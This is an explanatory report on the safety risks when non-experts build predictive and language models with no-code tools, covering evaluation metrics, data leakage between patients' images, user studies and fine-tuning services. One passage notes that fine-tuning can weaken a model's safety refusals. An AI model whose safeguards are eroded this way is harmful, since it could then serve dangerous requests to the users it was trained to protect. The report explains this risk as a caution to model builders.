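# Safety Risks When Non-Experts Build and Deploy AI Models with No-Code Tools

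## Building a model without code, and how its quality is measured

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. Its builder collects cases with known answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until the outputs fit those answers. For decades this required programming skills and some knowledge of statistics. No-code tools remove the programming. The user uploads data, fills in a form or types a request in plain language, and the software trains, adapts or deploys a model. Google Cloud's *Train and use your own models* advertises "high-quality models with minimal technical effort".

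People who build models with no-code tools are often non-experts only in the sense that they have no formal training in machine learning or statistics. They may be surgeons, accountants or even good programmers. Some build predictive models, which give a new case a label or a number, such as whether a scan shows disease or a customer will leave. Others take a language or image model that a company has already trained and train it a little further on their own examples.

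Predictive models and language models fail in different ways. A predictive model can score far better in testing than it performs in use, and people may act on its output before anyone notices the gap. Further training can make a language model stop refusing harmful requests, or behave badly on subjects that the user's examples didn't cover. Software detects some of these faults but misses others, and a builder who has never heard of them can miss them too.

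### Uploading labelled data

A hypothetical eye doctor, similar to the clinicians in several published studies, has 10,000 photographs of retinas, 1,000 of them from eyes with glaucoma. She wants software that flags the eyes a specialist should examine. She uses AutoML (automated machine learning), which chooses, trains and scores a predictive model from labelled data. Google Cloud's *AutoML beginner's guide* divides the work into five steps: gathering the data, preparing it, training the model, evaluating it and deploying it.

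She controls almost all of the first two steps. She decides what question the model should answer, which photographs to include and how to label each one. Google asks for at least 100 images per label, recommends 1,000, and suggests that the rarest label have at least a tenth as many examples as the most common. Her collection meets these guidelines, but some of its labels may still be wrong, and training treats them all as correct. *Democratizing Artificial Intelligence Imaging Analysis With Automated Machine Learning* (Thirunavukarasu, Elangovan and colleagues, 2023), a tutorial for clinicians, tells readers to set up a procedure for settling disagreements between labellers.

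The tool handles the training. Unless she specifies otherwise, it randomly assigns 80% of her photographs to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing. Google Cloud's *About data splits for AutoML models* describes this default as working well in most cases. The tool then searches through model designs and settings, which specialists otherwise do by trial and error. She sees little of this process. Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021) observed in *Whither AutoML?* that Google's service neither let users choose the type of model nor showed them its internals, whereas Amazon's let them export the code.

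The doctor regains control on the results page, where she can move a slider that sets the score threshold, the level of confidence at which a photograph counts as glaucoma. The slider is only for trying out thresholds, which is easy to miss. Google leaves it to the user to enforce the chosen threshold once the model is in service. The doctor also decides whether the scores are good enough and whether to deploy the model.

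### What the scores measure

Those scores depend on the three-way split of the data. The tool uses the training set to adjust the model's parameters, and the validation set to compare candidate designs and tune their settings. The validation score is a poor final measure of quality because the winner among many candidates usually owes part of its score to luck. So the tool keeps a test set out of both steps and uses it at the end to estimate how the model will do on new cases.

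Suppose the doctor's test set holds 1,000 photographs, 100 of them with glaucoma, and the results look like this:

| | Eye has glaucoma | Eye is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the photograph | 80 | 40 |
| Model does not flag it | 20 | 860 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, which is 80 plus 860 out of 1,000, or 94%. Precision is the share of flagged photographs that were glaucoma cases, 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall, which physicians call sensitivity, is the share of glaucoma cases that the model flagged, 80 out of 100, or 80%.

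The 94% accuracy is the least informative of the three measures, because a program that called every eye healthy would reach 90% on these photographs without finding any glaucoma. Improving recall usually lowers precision. If the doctor lowers the threshold, the model flags more photographs, so it misses fewer cases but usually raises more false alarms. Software can't decide the right balance for her, because it depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a needless referral.

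The figures also depend on the mix of patients. Suppose she lends the model to a screening service where one eye in a hundred has glaucoma, and it still catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags about 4.4% of healthy eyes. Out of 1,000 eyes, it would flag 8 with glaucoma and 44 without, so precision would drop from 67% to about 15% even though the model hadn't changed.

This is called distribution shift, a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. Here the mix of patients causes the shift, but a new camera or a different hospital can also cause one.

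A different fault, data leakage, occurs when training or evaluation uses information that would not be available once the model is deployed, which makes the test score too high. Google gives the example of a model that predicts who will subscribe next month from a table that already contains their future payments.

Both faults affect how the doctor should test her model. If many of her patients contributed several photographs, a random split will put some people in both the training set and the test set. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues therefore advise clinicians to split the data by hand, patient by patient. In *Clinician-Led Code-Free Deep Learning for Detecting Papilledema and Pseudopapilledema*, clinicians with little coding experience chose their three platforms because each allowed such a split. They also wrote their own script to compute the scores. The standard check for distribution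 shift is external validation, which means testing the model on data from a source that wasn't used to build it. A clean split of the doctor's own photographs can't replace this, because they all come from her clinic.

A newcomer may have trouble finding out which images a score comes from. According to Microsoft's *What is Custom Vision?*, the image service's algorithm calculates its accuracy "by testing itself on the same images" that the user submitted. Read literally, this means that no images are set aside for testing. It may only mean that the service holds back some of the submitted images from training and tests on those, but someone who doesn't know the difference has no reason to ask.

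### The case for wider access

The eye doctor's knowledge is still a good argument for giving these tools to people like her. She knows what glaucoma looks like, which photographs are unusable and what happens to a patient after a referral, all of which a hired data scientist would have to learn from her. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues add that specialists' time is scarce and that privacy rules make it hard to share patient data with outside collaborators. Xin and colleagues interviewed sixteen AutoML users and concluded that human knowledge of the subject fills gaps left by the automation. But their interviewees were experienced, with an average of ten years in programming and five in machine learning.

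Models built without code can also perform well. In *Comparing code-free deep learning models to expert-designed models for detecting retinal diseases*, an ophthalmology resident with no coding experience and a postdoctoral AI researcher separately built models to sort retinal scans into five categories, using the same 1,173 scans. On video scans, the resident's code-free model was less accurate than the custom one (94.1% against 96.7%) but had a higher area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance across all thresholds (0.984 against 0.901). On still images, the code-free model was as accurate as the best custom model. These are point estimates from a single internal dataset, so small gaps in either direction mean little, and the results don't show how either model would perform at another hospital.

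*Code-Free Automated Machine Learning for Referable Glaucoma Classification From Retinal Fundus Photographs* describes a project very similar to the invented doctor's. Without writing code, the investigators used Google's service to build a classifier with 92.5% precision and recall, again on an internal test set. Jungo and Hewer's *Code-free machine learning for classification of central nervous system histopathology images* (2023) likewise found such tools accurate enough to be potentially useful in practice to people who don't code, but the same two platforms also reported about 80% accuracy after training on meaningless labels.

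On this evidence, a physician with well-labelled images can build a model without code that is about as good as a specialist's. The studies provide much less evidence on whether a physician working alone would notice a bad model, because research teams built the models and knew that a test score needs checking.

### Fine-tuning a language model

Suppose the doctor next wants software that answers patients' messages the way her clinic does. The quickest way is to write instructions telling an existing chatbot to be brief, never change a prescription, and send emergencies to the hospital. The service adds these instructions to every conversation. This doesn't train the model or change its parameters, so deleting the instructions restores the original chatbot. Many "custom chatbots" are made this way, and their faults come mostly from the underlying model or the instructions.

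Fine-tuning goes further by changing the model's parameters. She uploads a file of example conversations, each pairing a patient's message with the reply she would want. A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. For each example, the training procedure measures how improbable her preferred reply is under the model (the loss) and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that reply more probable. After hundreds or thousands of examples, the model's replies reflect her clinic's tone and habits, including any bad habits in the file.

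Adjusting every parameter of a large model takes a lot of computer memory. A common shortcut, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. For a large table of the model's original parameters, *W*, LoRA adds the product of two thin tables, *B* and *A*, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, LoRA trains only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many.

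The models that people fine-tune have usually already been through safety training. In this step, the developer trains the model further on examples and ratings of good and bad answers, so that it refuses harmful requests and behaves acceptably in general. The effects are stored in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned, so a user who fine-tunes it on new examples can weaken the refusals without meaning to. LoRA does not prevent this by itself, because the tables it adds change the whole model's output.

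A hosted fine-tuning service runs the training on the provider's computers, and it typically chooses the hardware and offers default settings. The doctor chooses the starting model and writes or collects the examples. She then has to judge the result with less help than AutoML gave her. A falling loss means that the model is getting closer to her sample replies, but she won't know how it responds to a patient who asks for something dangerous unless she tests for that.

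### Asking an AI agent to do it

A third route opened to a wider public in late 2025, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, published instructions and scripts that let coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code train models on request. In Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025), the user types one sentence naming a model and a dataset. The agent checks the format of the data, picks the hardware and prepares a training script. It then shows the user a plan that lists the machine, the expected time (about twenty minutes in the example), the cost (about thirty cents) and the name under which the finished model will appear online. It submits the job once the user agrees. For models above three billion parameters, it applies LoRA without being asked.

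The approval screen in the example covers money and logistics, but it doesn't show the content of the training examples or any test of the finished model. The data check reports a dataset as ready for ordinary fine-tuning once it finds a column of messages laid out as conversations, so a file of dangerously wrong medical replies would pass if the columns were right. Anthropic's *Hugging Face Skills* explains that the plugin does include a tool for running evaluations, which the user can ask it to use.

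An agent can also handle the doctor's first kind of project. In *Comparing manual vs. automated machine learning and deep learning models*, ChatGPT-o3 wrote a complete AutoML program to predict which elderly hip-fracture patients would die within a year, and the researchers ran the code unmodified. However, they had designed the prompt to reproduce the method of their own hand-built models. A clinician who typed "predict who will die" would leave many of the choices about method to the agent, which can make errors of its own.

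### What is on offer in late 2026

Google still offers AutoML for images and tables on the platform formerly called Vertex AI (AI Magazine, *Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, 2026). It ended the text and video versions in 2025 and directs those customers to prompting or tuning its Gemini language models. This moves someone who wants to sort customer comments from the first route to the second, which has different faults. Amazon's equivalent is SageMaker Canvas, which AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Canvas* describes as a way to build predictive models from tables, text or images without code. Microsoft will support Custom Vision for existing customers until September 2028 and suggests Azure Machine Learning's AutoML as a replacement.

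Amazon and Google are restricting or retiring some of their tools for checking models. On 30 July 2026, Amazon stopped accepting new customers for SageMaker Clarify, which looks for bias and helps explain predictions, and Model Monitor, which checks deployed models for shifts in their data. Classmethod's *Here is a summary of AWS service terminations and maintenance mode transitions* (2026) lists Canvas, Amazon's tool for building models, as unaffected. Google will shut down Vertex Explainable AI, its service for explaining predictions, in March 2027 and points users to open-source libraries, which require code.

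OpenAI is phasing out hosted fine-tuning. In May 2026, it barred organisations that had never fine-tuned a model from starting, and even active customers cannot create new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models, which for GPT-4o means 14 January. Microsoft, by contrast, extended GPT-4o training for its current customers in February. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a company blog post, puts the number of these customers in the hundreds. Google has been expanding what users can do from a web page. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe a preview that lets users run reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its answers, from the console. Hugging Face has since added ML Intern, an agent that takes requests in plain English,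 according to KDnuggets' *Getting Started with Hugging Face ML Intern*. It runs from a command line, and setting up the earlier package requires typing commands and creating an access token, so neither yet suits someone who has never opened a terminal.

The number of non-experts who build models this way is unknown. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than two million public models. Constellation Research quotes a later count of 151,448 models derived from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and change), with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing each day. These totals include both hobbyists and professionals, and they count copies that were only compressed. The nearest figure for training on request is the 34,575 installs that Anthropic lists for the Hugging Face plugin, but an install may never lead to a trained model.

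## How people without machine-learning training judge their models

The fullest account of how untrained people judge their own models is *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models* (Yang, Suh and colleagues, 2018), although most of the people in it could program. The researchers interviewed 14 non-experts who were building models for their own purposes and 10 consultants, trained data scientists whom some non-experts had hired to help. Another 98 non-experts answered an online survey, which mainly asked them to describe a recent project in detail. The researchers counted people as non-experts if they had no degree in machine learning, artificial intelligence, statistics or mathematics. The non-experts they interviewed included software engineers, a botanist who wanted to monitor the health of plants and an artist who made wearable robots.

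### Accuracy as the only measure

Almost all of the non-experts judged a model only by its percentage accuracy. Some interviewees put a model into use once that figure "looked good", unaware of likely problems such as bias. None mentioned overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training examples and does worse on new ones. Whatever their experience, the interviewees didn't doubt that their models were valid, and they trusted the results more than their consultants did.

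The non-experts thought of an algorithm as something that takes in data and returns predictions and a score, and they adjusted it until the score was good enough. This often produced a high score. When the score stopped rising, most knew only to add more data. Nobody reported removing an input from the model to see what happened. But a score raised by repeated adjustment is partly due to luck, as is the winning design's validation score. And as the glaucoma example showed, even a correctly measured accuracy can be high for a useless model.

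*Machine Learning Experiences* (2025) describes a group of software testers who built a model to predict which fixes to a program would turn out to be bad. It scored above 95%, and they were "ecstatic". Then they realised that bad fixes were rare in their data, so a model that always answered "good fix" would also have scored very high. The testers had written their own code, and it included no warning about this problem.

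For some projects, a rough check is enough. One developer whom Yang and colleagues interviewed trained a model to recognise sounds in his home, such as the ding of the microwave. It worked well only in his home, but that was the only place he needed it. A rough check isn't enough for a recruiter who builds a model to sort job candidates, another of their examples, because next year's applicants may not resemble last year's, and a rejected candidate can't easily tell that the model was wrong.

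The consultants worked much more cautiously. Some spent up to two months deciding what the model should predict and whether the data could support it. They started with a simple model and changed one part at a time, so they knew what had caused a failure. Almost all of them built checkpoints into the work; one would not train a model if too much of the data was missing. After deployment, they monitored the incoming data and the model's performance for weeks. Of these habits, monitoring matters most for distribution shift, because a test score from before deployment can't reflect later changes.

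These findings rest on what people told the researchers. Someone who doesn't bring up overfitting when describing a project may still know what it is. Some of what the study reports about non-experts comes from consultants, who earn their living from clients' difficulties. The researchers didn't test the models, so the study can't show how many were bad.

The consultants also thought that clients trusted a model more when they had helped build it. *Fits and Starts* (Crisan and Fiore-Gartland, 2021) reviews two experiments that suggest otherwise. In both, accuracy figures alone did not raise people's trust in automatically produced results. In one, working with a model lowered people's confidence in it even when their guidance had made it more accurate. However, both experiments used paid crowdworkers, who had less reason to want the model to succeed than someone who had built it for their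 own project.

### Statistical training and programming skill

Most of the non-experts in the 2018 study were trained software engineers, and only one of the 98 survey respondents couldn't program. That person built a model with Excel and Weka, a machine-learning program with a graphical interface. Most of the others preferred to write code because they could copy working examples from the internet. The consultants, who judged models more carefully, favoured drag-and-drop tools. The study is therefore not evidence against no-code tools, since the people who looked only at accuracy mostly worked in code. They lacked training in statistics, and this is still a problem. *EasyClassifier* (2026), which presents a tool for researchers who don't program, notes that few of them have formal training in evaluating machine-learning results.

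Yang and colleagues saw a possible advantage in code. People who copy a published script often get sensible steps for preparing data and evaluating a model without having to understand them. The graphical tools of the time offered nothing similar. Current AutoML services narrow this difference by splitting the data and computing several scores by default.

In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied crowdworkers, who are closer to the typical no-code user. They paid 100 people to teach a web app on their phones to tell apart three similar household objects, such as spice jars. Nobody wrote code, and 51 of the participants had either never heard of machine learning or didn't know what it does. Each participant took 30 photographs of every object for training, then five for testing. The researchers asked for a model that would recognise the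 objects "anywhere, anytime, for anyone", and promised a bonus for a robust one.

Most participants understood that training needs variety, and 77 varied their training photographs, for example by changing the distance or angle. They were less thorough when testing. Thirty didn't vary their test photographs at all, so their tests couldn't show whether the model would work in another room or in different lighting. Only 21 changed the background during testing, compared with 39 during training.

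The researchers then asked what people would do differently in a second attempt, and 22 said they would change nothing. These participants' models had an average F1 score of 0.981 on their own test photographs, compared with about 0.75 for all participants. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with a maximum of 1.) The satisfied group may have built better models or set easier tests. Hong and colleagues couldn't tell which, because everyone had chosen different objects and there was no common test set. Models did not improve on average in the second attempt, and fewer people varied the background in training than in the first.

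Knowing something about machine learning may have helped a little. Of the 51 participants who didn't know what it does, 19 (37%) ran a test with no variety, compared with 11 of the other 49 (22%). In a group this small, that gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers also acknowledge that the participants, who had no use for the finished model, may have limited their effort. A shop owner who needed the model to work might test it more thoroughly.

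### What AutoML users cannot see

Even a user who wants to check a model properly may lack the means. For *AutoML in The Wild*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people who had used AutoML at work, in fields including healthcare, finance and marketing. Two of them described AutoML as a "double black box". A trained model is already hard to interpret, and AutoML also hides how it produced the model. One data scientist recalled a platform that gave precision as its only measure for classification. In the glaucoma example, precision alone would not reveal the 20 diseased eyes the model missed.

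The interviewees worked around these gaps. Some calculated their own measures or checked results by hand. A software engineer in finance compared AutoML's credit scores with those from her company's earlier model and treated a large difference as a warning. Others looked at learning curves, which plot a model's performance as training proceeds, or ran the AutoML search several times to see how much the results varied. Several were wary of using AutoML for high-stakes work such as medical diagnosis.

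Most of these checks require resources or experience that a first-time builder doesn't have. The engineer could compare scores only because her company already had a model it trusted, and someone who has never seen a bad learning curve can learn little from looking at one. Sun and colleagues report that users with less expertise relied more on whatever the platform offered and were less likely to devise their own checks. This is plausible, but the study is weak evidence for it. All 19 participants had 2 to 16 years of machine-learning experience, more than half had used tools built inside their own organisations, and the researchers caution that the sample doesn't permit comparisons. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland interviewed 29 data scientists, analysts and managers, who similarly worried that AutoML was widening a gap in knowledge about data. These are also professionals' opinions, and nobody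 in that study measured the gap.

### What structured guidance changed

If missing knowledge is the problem, a tool might supply it when users need it. Detjen, Finster and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments*, where 18 people had to plan a model to predict strokes from hospital data. The paper calls the participants beginners, but most were students in technical subjects, and on average they had almost four years of programming experience and a year and a half of machine-learning experience.

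The researchers had planted faults in the data. One added column recorded whether a patient was alive three months after a stroke, and it contained values only for people who had had one. A model could use that column to identify every stroke in the data, but not to predict a future one. The researchers deleted the body mass index of 200 stroke patients and filled in the missing values for everyone without a stroke, so that a blank cell identified a stroke patient. They also added 100 duplicate rows. Participants saw an extract of the data and a summary of each column.

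They then did two exercises. In the first, they chose steps such as "data splitting" and "model evaluation" from a list that also contained wrong steps, and put them in order. They earned two points for each of the 11 required steps and lost one for each omission, wrong step or ordering error. The second was a quiz about specific choices, including which faults the data contained, how to split it and which measure to use. The quiz tested for the weakness that the 2018 study had described. Choosing plain accuracy as the measure earned three points out of eight, because accuracy does not account for the rarity of strokes or the greater harm of missing one.

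For the first half hour, participants could use any help they liked, including ChatGPT. They then watched a video about mlguide, a tool in which users answer questions about their problem and get a ranking of suitable methods based on published evidence, and used it to revise their answers. The average score for the workflow rose from 5.67 to 7.78 out of 22. Someone who picks six of the required steps and makes no other mistake would score 7, so the plans were still far from complete. More experienced participants gained more. Scores on the quiz didn't improve significantly, and participants didn't choose suitable measures more often. Their confidence barely changed, from 4.72 to 4.94 on a seven-point scale.

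The improvement in the workflows may not be due to mlguide. Everyone worked first without the tool and then with it, so they also had more time and a second look at their answers. A control group that revised its answers without the tool would have separated these effects. Detjen and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order limits what they can conclude about causes.

The quiz result needs equal caution, because 18 people are too few to rule out a modest gain. The researchers calculated that 16 participants would be enough to detect a small effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but the usual formula for comparing the same people before and after gives about 90. The study does show that people with some training who were free to ask a chatbot produced poor plans at the first attempt, and that a better-looking plan can still contain unsuitable choices.

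### Whether no-code users miss more than coders

This evidence does not establish whether people miss more faults when they build models without code. A no-code tool hides the steps in which many mistakes occur, so its users have fewer chances to notice them, but it also performs some of those steps correctly every time. One AutoML user told Xin and colleagues in an interview that training needed less human intervention because there were fewer errors. People who write code also leak test data into training, as *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) documents, so they are not a reliable standard of comparison.

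Two studies have compared no-code tools with writing code, but neither counted the faults people missed. In a second experiment, Detjen and colleagues had the same 18 people carry out a simple task in a visual no-code environment and in Google Colab, an online notebook for writing code. Participants found the no-code environment more stimulating, but the two didn't differ significantly in workload or acceptance. The task came with step-by-step instructions, so participants had little chance to make or catch a methodological mistake.

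Yao, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Model-Driven AutoML in Data and Model Management*, asked 15 people to build image and text classifiers both by describing the task in plain language and by using an AutoML library in a code notebook, in random order. With plain language, 93% of participants completed the image task and all completed the text task, compared with 73% and 67% in the notebook. They also took about half as long and produced more accurate models with plain language. Nearly three quarters of the participants already knew Python, so the benefit wasn't confined to people who couldn't program.

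But the data were clean and balanced, so participants had no faults to find, and the study judged models by their accuracy. Even the reported accuracy is doubtful. The text examples came from SST-2, a public collection of film-review sentences, and the text model behind the plain-language tool had already been fine-tuned on that collection. Unless the researchers used SST-2 sentences that the model had not been trained on, data leakage inflated its score. The paper also gives 93.34% as both the share of participants who did better with plain language and the average accuracy of their models, which suggests a reporting error.

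A convincing comparison would have to separate the effect of coding from that of statistical training. Researchers could recruit people with and without statistical training, then randomly assign half of each group to a no-code tool and half to a notebook. Everyone would get the same data with the same planted faults, decide whether the model was fit for use, and predict how well it would do on new cases. The researchers would count the faults each group caught and compare the predictions with the model's results on data from another source. They could use the altered stroke data for part of the test. No published study appears to have made this comparison, so the claim that no-code users miss more faults than coders remains a reasonable guess.

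### Test-driven machine teaching

Yang and colleagues proposed a remedy that doesn't depend on settling this question. Their approach, test-driven machine teaching, would require users to say what they expect of a model before they see a score. It builds on *Machine Teaching* (2017), which argued that people who know a subject could teach models themselves if tools let them express what they know. It also draws on software engineering, where programmers often write a program's tests before they write the program.

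The eye doctor from the previous section would begin by choosing photographs that her model must get right. She might include early glaucoma, a slightly blurred image and some healthy eyes that look suspicious. The tool would warn her if her choices were lopsided, for instance if they all showed disease. Lopsided choices are common among non-experts, according to the 2018 study. The tool would then point out serious flaws in the data and recommend inputs and algorithms that suit her cases. After training, it would show her the model's answer for each photograph and suggest ways to fix the failures. If a model with 94% accuracy missed all her early cases, she would no longer consider it good.

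This suits non-experts, who already think in terms of inputs and outputs, and it uses knowledge that the doctor has and the software lacks. The crowdworkers' narrow test photographs suggest that the warnings would be essential, because many people choose tests that are too easy when left to themselves. Hong and colleagues also recommended that tools help users create test examples.

The method also has weaknesses that good warnings wouldn't remove. If the doctor keeps adjusting the model until it passes all her cases, those cases serve as validation data, and she still needs a separate test set. Hand-picked cases would also miss most data leakage. For example, a stroke model that relies on a survival column that gives away the answer would pass every test drawn from the same table. Her own photographs couldn't replace external validation either.

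Yang and colleagues offered the method as a design concept to inspire other researchers and left its evaluation to future work. Eight years later, no one seems to have published a test of it with users. The nearest result is for a simpler remedy, training videos. *Human-AI Interaction Design in Machine Teaching* (2022), a review of the field, reports that one research group found videos of three to five minutes were enough for newcomers to match expert teachers. Those videos taught people to use a particular machine-teaching system, which is a narrower skill than recognising that a model with a high score is unfit for use.

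## Data leakage: two platforms that scored about 80% on meaningless labels

A careful reader could have spotted the leak in the stroke exercise by noticing the survival column in the table. Leakage can also happen when every column and label is correct. Patric Jungo and Ekkehard Hewer, pathology researchers at the University of Bern, demonstrated this in *Code-free machine learning for classification of central nervous system histopathology images* by giving two no-code platforms a task with nothing to learn.

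The researchers wanted to know whether pathologists could classify brain tissue without writing code. They scanned stained slides, picked up to 14 representative areas from each case and saved each as an image. Most of their experiments used real diagnoses. As a control, they took 500 images of a single tumour type, IDH-mutant astrocytoma, and labelled them by whether the laboratory's case number was even or odd. The even group had 251 images from 26 cases, and the odd group had 249 from 25. A case number has nothing to do with how a tumour looks, so a valid test should have given a score near 50%.

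Google AutoML reported precision and recall of 80.8%, and Microsoft Custom Vision reported 78%. Jungo and Hewer then tried both models on images from cases outside the training data. Google's model got 82% of the odd images right but only 34% of the even ones. Microsoft's got 88% and 6%. Both models answered "odd" most of the time, and averaging the two classes gives 58% for Google and 47% for Microsoft, which Jungo and Hewer judged to be pure chance. They don't say how many new cases they used, so nobody can calculate how unusual Google's 58% is, but the labels had no real pattern to learn.

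Both platforms give a confidence percentage with each answer, but these percentages gave no warning of the problem. On the new cases, they averaged 76.3% for Google and 72% for Microsoft.

### Patients on both sides of the split

Each case supplied about ten images, which explains how a model could score well above 50%. In a hypothetical case numbered 1018, the ten images share the look of one person's tumour and one slide, such as how dense the cells are and how dark the stain is. A random split puts about eight of them in the training set with the label "even", and training adjusts the model's parameters until that look produces the answer "even". Another of the ten goes to the test set and has the same look, so the model answers "even" and the platform counts a success. The model has learned to recognise individual patients' slides and attach an arbitrary label to each, which doesn't help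 it label slides from a new patient.

Jungo and Hewer attribute the high scores to overfitting to random differences between the cases. They don't identify the differences, but their slides came from two decades of work in one laboratory, so the staining may well have varied. In their discussion of another experiment, they note that both platforms drew their training and test images from the same cases.

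Google Cloud's default 80/10/10 split ignores which patient an image came from, so almost every test image has another image from the same patient in the training set. If a patient has ten images and one is in the test set, each of the other nine has a 20% chance of landing in the validation or test set. The probability that all nine do is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. (The real figure is slightly lower because the split fills fixed quotas.) On average, about seven of the nine are in the training set.

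Having fewer images per patient doesn't help much. With *n* images per patient, the chance that a test image has no other image from the same patient in training is still 0.2^(*n* − 1). With three images per patient, 96% of test images have a match in training. If the eye doctor photographed both eyes of each patient once, the figure would be 80%.

Jungo and Hewer began their experiments in 2018 on an earlier version of Google's service. Google Cloud closed that version in July 2024 after moving its functions to the current platform. The current platform still splits data randomly by image by default, so the calculation also applies to a model trained there today.

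When the same patients appear in the training and test images, the score is also a poor guide to what data to collect. Jungo and Hewer drew training images from a larger variety of cases, but the platforms' scores didn't rise. The two researchers expected the extra variety to help with new patients, which a test on patients from the training data can't measure.

### Why another control scored about 45%

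In another control, Jungo and Hewer took 670 astrocytoma images from 67 cases and split each case's images equally between two classes. These labels were as meaningless as the even and odd labels, but Google's platform scored 45.3% and Microsoft's scored 45.5%.

Recognising a patient no longer helped, because each patient had about five images in each class. A model that identified the patient still had to guess the label, and it might have guessed slightly worse than chance. If a test image belongs to class A, the patient's other nine images are four from A and five from B, so a model that follows the majority will answer B. The shortfall may also be luck, since coin flips on a test set of 67 images (10% of the total) would score 45% or less more than one time in five.

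This result also helps clarify Microsoft's ambiguous statement, repeated in its *Quickstart*, that Custom Vision tests itself on the images the user submitted. If Custom Vision had tested its model on the training images, memorisation should have pushed the score well above 50% in this control too, so the service probably held some images back. In *Model selection metric in Custom Vision*, a question on Microsoft's user forum, GGG9 cites an older Microsoft guide for the claim that the service uses k-fold cross-validation. This method divides the images into *k* groups and uses each group to test a model trained on the others. It keeps a model from being tested on its own training images, but it still splits siblings across groups unless someone forms the groups by patient.

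Anyone can repeat the even-and-odd control without code by relabelling the images and training once more. All images from the same patient have to get the same label. Someone who shuffled the labels image by image would get a score near 50% and might wrongly conclude that the split was sound.

### A real diagnosis on unseen cases

This kind of leakage doesn't make every high score false. Jungo and Hewer also trained both platforms to tell glioma, a tumour that starts in the brain, from a metastasis, which has spread there from elsewhere. Google's platform reported 98.4% and Microsoft's 96.9%. The researchers then set aside 18 glioma cases and 10 metastasis cases, retrained on the rest, and tested the models on the 288 images from the cases they had set aside. Google's model classified 274 correctly (95%) in one run and 279 (97%) in another. Microsoft's classified 282 correctly (98%) in both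 runs.

The scores held up because gliomas and metastases differ in ways that recur from patient to patient, so a model that learns those differences can apply them to slides from new patients. When the labels were based on even and odd numbers, a model could learn only features specific to individual patients.

Jungo and Hewer call this test external validation, although the unseen cases came from the same laboratory and scanner. The test rules out shared patients as the source of the score, but it can't show how the model would do on another hospital's slides, a limit the researchers acknowledge. It also included only 28 unseen patients, and ten images of one tumour are much weaker evidence than images of ten tumours. The platforms again reported high certainty for their few wrong answers, averaging between 78.5% and 91.6% depending on the platform, run and type of error.

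The results are less clear for harder tasks, such as telling astrocytomas from oligodendrogliomas, which can be difficult even for experienced neuropathologists. Google reported 88.6% on this task and Microsoft 83.5%, but the paper gives no separate results on unseen cases. Microsoft's figure is only 5.5 points above what the same service reported for even and odd numbers. The comparison is rough because the tumour task had more than twice as many cases, but it leaves unclear how much of the 83.5% reflects differences between the tumours.

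### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort leakage into eight types, which fall into three groups:

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not kept apart | No test set | Scoring a model on the cases it learned from |
| | Joint preparation | Copying rare cases to balance the data before splitting it |
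| | Joint selection of inputs | Choosing columns by how well they predict the answer in the whole dataset |
| | Duplicates | The same record in both sets |
| Illegitimate inputs | Inputs that stand in for the answer | Using blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure |
| Test set unlike the intended use | Leakage from the future | Testing on data older than the training data |
| | Related examples | Images of one patient in both sets |
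| | Sampling bias | Leaving borderline cases out of a test for autism |

An AutoML service that splits the raw data first prevents three types of leakage: having no test set, preparing the training and test data together, and using both to select inputs. Users lose this protection if they do some of the preparation in a spreadsheet beforehand, for instance by filling blank cells with an average of all rows. Software can find a fourth type, exact duplicates, by comparing records. The other four types depend on facts that the uploaded file may not contain, such as which images belong to one person, what a doctor will know at the moment of prediction, and where the model will be used.

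Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024) argue in *Don't Push the Button!* that sampling bias isn't leakage, because it distorts the evaluation without passing any information to the model. Either way, the model will perform worse than someone relying on the score would expect.

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 paper collected reviews from 17 fields that together identified 294 papers affected by leakage. The May 2024 count on their project page, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, was 648 papers in 30 fields, drawn from 41 reviews. Eleven of those reviews list related examples in both the training and test data as one of the faults.

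The total doesn't show how common leakage is, because it comes from reviews that set out to find errors and used different methods. Among the reviews that found related examples, one reported faults in 18 of 122 neuroimaging papers, and another in all 17 satellite-imaging papers it examined. Kapoor and Narayanan treat their count as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

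Kapoor and Narayanan did check the code in one field, civil war prediction. Papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models far outperformed logistic regression, an older statistical method. In one paper, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. In another, some inputs stood in for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors in the four papers that made the comparison, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression. They add that a reader could not have found any of these errors in the text of the papers.

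Researchers publishing in their own fields made these errors, so expertise alone does not prevent leakage. Narayanan, a computer scientist, says on the Princeton University page that he has made such mistakes several times and expects to make them again. Apicella and colleagues still suspect that easy tools make the problem worse by encouraging people to "push the button". They may be right, but some of the evidence they cite comes from people who wrote code. One study they describe found signs of leakage in about 30% of 100,000 publicly available programs. They caution that the study's method could also flag legitimate code, because it did not account for each program's purpose.

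### What a leakage detector measures

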